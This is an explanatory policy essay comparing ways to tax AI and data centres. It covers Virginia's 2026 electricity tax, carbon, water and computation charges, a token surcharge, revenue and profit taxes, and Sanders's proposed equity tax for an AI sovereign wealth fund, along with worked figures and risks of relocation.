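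The right base depends on what the tax is for. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct harm from taxes that redistribute gains or pay for government oversight. A corrective tax should fall on the harmful activity, or on the nearest thing to it that officials can measure, and the taxpayer must be able to reduce whatever is taxed. A government that only wants revenue can tax sales or profits without estimating the harm.

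These aims can conflict, because a corrective tax raises less money the better it works. If a tax of $10 a ton led companies to cut their emissions from 100 million tons to 20 million, it would raise $200 million instead of $1 billion.

| Tax base | Harm it tracks | Who would probably bear it | Main way to avoid it | Can officials measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Demand on the grid, and pollution roughly | Data centres' customers | Build elsewhere | Yes |
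| Carbon | Climate damage | Electricity users | Use cleaner power, as intended, or build elsewhere | Yes, at power plants |
| Water | Local shortages, if the rate varies by place and season | Data centres' customers | Cool with air, which usually takes more electricity | Yes |
| Computation | Energy use, roughly | AI companies and their customers | Compute abroad | Partly |
| Tokens sold | No harm closely | AI users | Run a free model on one's own computers | Sales yes, token counts not reliably |
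| Revenue | No harm closely | AI users | Relabel AI products as something else | Yes for a whole company, poorly for AI alone |
| Profit | No harm | Mostly shareholders | Report the profit in a low-tax country | Yes for a whole company, poorly for AI alone |
| Company shares | No harm directly | Owners and future founders | Stay below the threshold or start the company abroad | Yes |

### Electricity, carbon and water

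In 2026 Virginia became the first American state to tax the electricity data centres use, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. It covers electricity a centre generates itself, so a company can't avoid the tax by running its own gas turbines. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds anything above that to the operators in proportion to what they paid.

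The rate is $11 per megawatt-hour. The two national estimates of the health damage from data centres' electricity were $18 and $38, and Muller's total, which includes climate damage, is about $98. So the tax is well below the harm, at least if Virginia's electricity is about as dirty as the average. It is also small for the companies paying it, which would owe about $96,000 for each megawatt of computers running all year, or roughly 1 per cent of what an AI data centre can earn from that megawatt.

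The refund lowers the average tax per kilowatt-hour as the industry grows, whereas a tax meant to correct harm would not fall as the harm rises. Operators reach the $600 million limit when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used 80 billion, the average tax after refunds would be 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Haner, in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, notes that the tax rate does not depend on how the electricity is made, so operators have no tax reason to choose cleaner power. A carbon tax would give them one. *AI Cap-and-Trade* puts average emissions from American electricity at 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. At $190 per ton, the tax would be about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, while solar power would not be taxed.

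*AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to curb data centres' emissions with a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A similar objection applies, because the tax would also penalise centres that run on clean energy. But a centre that signs a contract with an existing wind farm may not cut total emissions, since other customers may just get more of the dirty power. Officials can avoid this problem by charging power plants for their emissions. That would no longer be a tax on AI, which is appropriate if the harm being taxed is pollution.

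Virginia's tax makes more sense as a way to raise money. The state kept a sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment that saved the industry $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). By 2025 the industry's exempt purchases had reached $33.2 billion. At Virginia's basic sales tax rate of 5.3 per cent, that is about $1.8 billion in lost tax, three times the maximum the new tax can raise. A state commission estimated that each dollar given up brought in 48 cents of other revenue, but Virginia is still probably giving the industry more through the exemption than it takes through the new tax.

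The revenue has gone towards healthcare. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built. The cap on revenue limits that danger, since once the industry reaches the cap, new centres add nothing to the state's share. Beyer (2026), in *Cornett says he’ll introduce a bill*, reports that a Republican lawmaker plans a bill to give the money to residential electricity customers instead, though Senate leaders think it is unlikely to pass. By 15 December 2026, a legislative committee is due to recommend further ways to raise revenue from data centres.

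A tax per kilowatt-hour also does nothing about power lines that a centre reserves but never uses. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing reserved capacity, and Ohio's minimum payments already work in a similar way.

Water is as easy to meter as electricity, but the harm from using a gallon depends on where and when a data centre uses it. Suppose a centre can cool its computers with either a million gallons of water or extra electricity costing $5,000. A tax of half a cent per gallon makes the two equally expensive. If the town has plenty of water in January and almost none in August, the rate should be close to zero in January and much higher in August. A single yearly rate would push the centre to save water even in January, when the town has plenty.

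### Computation

A government could tax the computation that AI uses. The EU's AI Act already uses the amount of computation in training as a sign of how risky a model may be. But computation is only a rough measure of the harm from electricity use, because a newer chip can do the same calculations with less electricity.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes tradable allowances for the power that AI companies use to run their models. It leaves out training, because a limit there might damage research. A regulator would give each company free allowances equal to

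past computation × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs for each unit of computation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean energy.

Suppose the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computation, and two companies each do 100 units of computation. Each gets 100 allowances. One company needs 80 units of power and can sell 20 allowances. The other needs 120 and has to buy 20. The allowances are free so that companies have less reason to move abroad.

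The paper also proves that companies would compute less. In a simple case of its model, a company's best amount of computation is

1 ÷ √(a + b),

where a is the cost of a unit of computation and b is the price of the allowance it uses up. If each is 1 cent, the allowances cut computation by 29 per cent.

The proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, but under the proposed formula they grow with the company's own past computation. Computation that uses up allowances this year therefore brings the company more allowances later. For a company exactly at the benchmark, the two amounts almost cancel out, so the scheme would do little to limit total computation. It would still reward companies for using less power per unit of computation, which is the paper's main aim.

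Chips would be easier to count than calculations because few companies make the most advanced ones, just as only a few hundred refineries added lead to American petrol. Ramzanali's list includes a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A tax on chip purchases would also apply to companies that run their own models, but it would be the same whether a chip sat idle or ran all day.

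### Tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a percentage surcharge on the tokens an AI company sells. At 10 per cent, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of tokens a customer buys. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, and small AI companies would be exempt.

The main purpose is revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on work, according to Ramzanali, and it would shrink if AI replaced workers. Irwin and colleagues rely on a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that taxes on labour can raise:

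(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how much taxed earnings shrink when the tax rate rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of national income when capital gets 40 per cent, but only 18 per cent when capital gets 80 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxes on consumption as long as people do most of the consuming. Unlike taxes on capital, these don't discourage saving and investment. If AI systems ever did nearly all the work and used most of the resources, governments would have to tax AI capital.

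A token tax has a particular advantage for countries without large AI companies, because a government would collect it where the customer is. Greece could tax tokens sold to customers in Greece even if the model ran in Texas.

But Irwin and colleagues also want to make companies less inclined to replace workers with AI, and their design can't do that, because a company that replaces its clerks with AI is not a final consumer and would pay nothing. Rajan's token tax does address layoffs, because firms would pay it. Exempting business use still makes sense if the tax is meant only to raise revenue, given the usual case against taxing what firms buy to make other things.

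Fleischer's objection to charging every unit the same rate applies to a token tax used as a corrective tax. Suppose tokens cost $2 per million and the tax is 10 per cent. A fraudster's 500-token email costs a tenth of a cent, and the tax adds a hundredth of a cent. A patient who uses 20,000 tokens to understand a diagnosis pays 40 times as much tax. The tax would also not stop the worthless web page in the earlier example, which cost one cent to generate and earned two, because the page would make money until the tax reached 100 per cent.

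Officials would also have trouble checking the count. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number varies between languages too. An AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold, or leave out the hidden ones that a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues propose three checks, each used if the one before it fails:

- The cloud company that runs the model compares the reported count with its own records.
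- The tax office charges for the average number of tokens that such a model uses, as Norway has done with standard prices for oil.
- Auditors get access to the model itself.

They accept that nobody has yet made the first two work, so auditors would currently need access to the model. This is less urgent under a percentage tax, because the tax office could often check customers' bills instead of counting tokens. But users of a free, ad-funded chatbot get no bill, and a company that runs a downloaded open model on its own machines buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find such companies.

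They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a company might learn to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations. Its computation tax would then halve, although the tokens could replace just as much human work. If the harm is pollution, however, the lower tax is right, because the company is probably using less electricity.

### Revenue, profit and company shares

Taxes on profit have the longest history but currently collect little from AI. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

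A tax on revenue would reach companies that lose money. If a company has sales of $100 million and costs of $120 million, a 21 per cent profit tax collects nothing, while a 5 per cent revenue tax collects $5 million. The revenue tax also raises the price of everything the company sells, including products that do no harm. A windfall tax, which takes a share of profits above a normal level, has less effect on prices, and for the same reason it does little to discourage harm.

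Profits from AI are hard to identify when a search engine or a word processor has AI built in. Faivre and Cen discuss making companies put their AI business in a separate subsidiary. They also discuss treating a product as AI if the company advertises it as AI, which would at least discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI.

The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz want AI companies to pay the tax in shares, according to Faivre and Cen. A company can hand over shares even if it has no profit or cash, and nobody has to value them. Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill for a similar tax in June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent of a company's equity once its annual AI sales reach $200 million, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business.

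A public fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to Americans. According to Fortune (2026), Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent dividend. That dividend would come to $350 billion, which is enough to cover the payments. But if the other shareholders got the same dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Large American companies usually pay dividends of only 1 or 2 per cent of their market value, and the leading AI developers have no profits from which to pay dividends.

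The tax gives a company no reason to do less harm, because it takes half the shares whatever the company does. The bill instead relies on a seven-person commission, which would vote the fund's shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An owner who represents the people harmed might well take the harm into account. But those people would also receive the dividends, so the commission could face the conflict that Yancey sees in Virginia, on a much larger scale.

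Because of the threshold, the owners of a start-up worth $4 billion, with annual AI sales of $199 million, would lose $2 billion if sales grew by $1 million. New investors would also have to allow for the tax. Suppose a $100 million investment has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion and otherwise fails. It is worth $150 million on average, but only $75 million if the government takes half of every success and bears none of the losses.

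Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans are in control. Senator Mark Kelly also wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has proposed one that would share the gains from owning AI.

### Relocation and lost innovation

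Analysts quoted by The Center Square say that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. Irwin and colleagues also cite evidence that innovators tend to move to countries with lower tax rates. How serious this risk is depends on what is taxed, because a company can build its next data centre in another state fairly easily but can't move its customers.

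A tax can make the harm worse if it pushes a data centre to a state with dirtier electricity. If a megawatt-hour does $20 of damage in one state and $40 in a neighbouring state with more coal plants, moving across the border doubles the damage from the data centre's electricity. Threats to move are sometimes weaker than they sound, though. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, technology companies long used the threat to defend their tax breaks in Virginia, but it lost force as other states considered limits of their own.

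Taxing customers where they live could provoke trade retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries could resist such pressure better than one country alone.

A tax could also slow the development of useful AI. Irwin and colleagues would exempt small companies and begin the tax only once AI profits are very large. They also warn that governments may lose interest in their citizens once most revenue comes from AI, so they recommend acting early. Legislators could do both by passing the tax now and having it take effect later.

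A tax only to pay for oversight could be too small to drive anyone away. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing, up to $10 million for 2026. At its cap, Virginia's electricity tax raises that much in about six days. Congress can also pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

### Harms that perhaps should not have a price

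Some harms have no good tax base, even in principle. Faivre and Cen consider how to tax the use of artists' and writers' work to train AI, and suggest tax credits for companies that pay them. A credit based on the total amount paid would favour a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid would favour many tiny payments. Neither the total nor the number of people would measure how much income a particular artist had lost.

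Faivre and Cen doubt that governments should tax privacy loss and discrimination. A tax on sulphur lets a company emit a ton if the ton is worth more to it than the damage. A tax on discrimination would let an employer turn away applicants because of their race if it paid enough. Most people think the employer has no right to do that at any price, and the revenue would not give the applicants the jobs. A ban with penalties is a better fit, even if the penalty would cost the employer the same as the tax, because paying a penalty doesn't make the practice lawful.

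This objection doesn't rule out Ben-Shahar's proposed tax on collecting data, which is aimed at harm to the public as a whole. That harm may not involve any particular person's rights. A government could tax a company on the amount of data it collects and still forbid it to publish someone's medical records.
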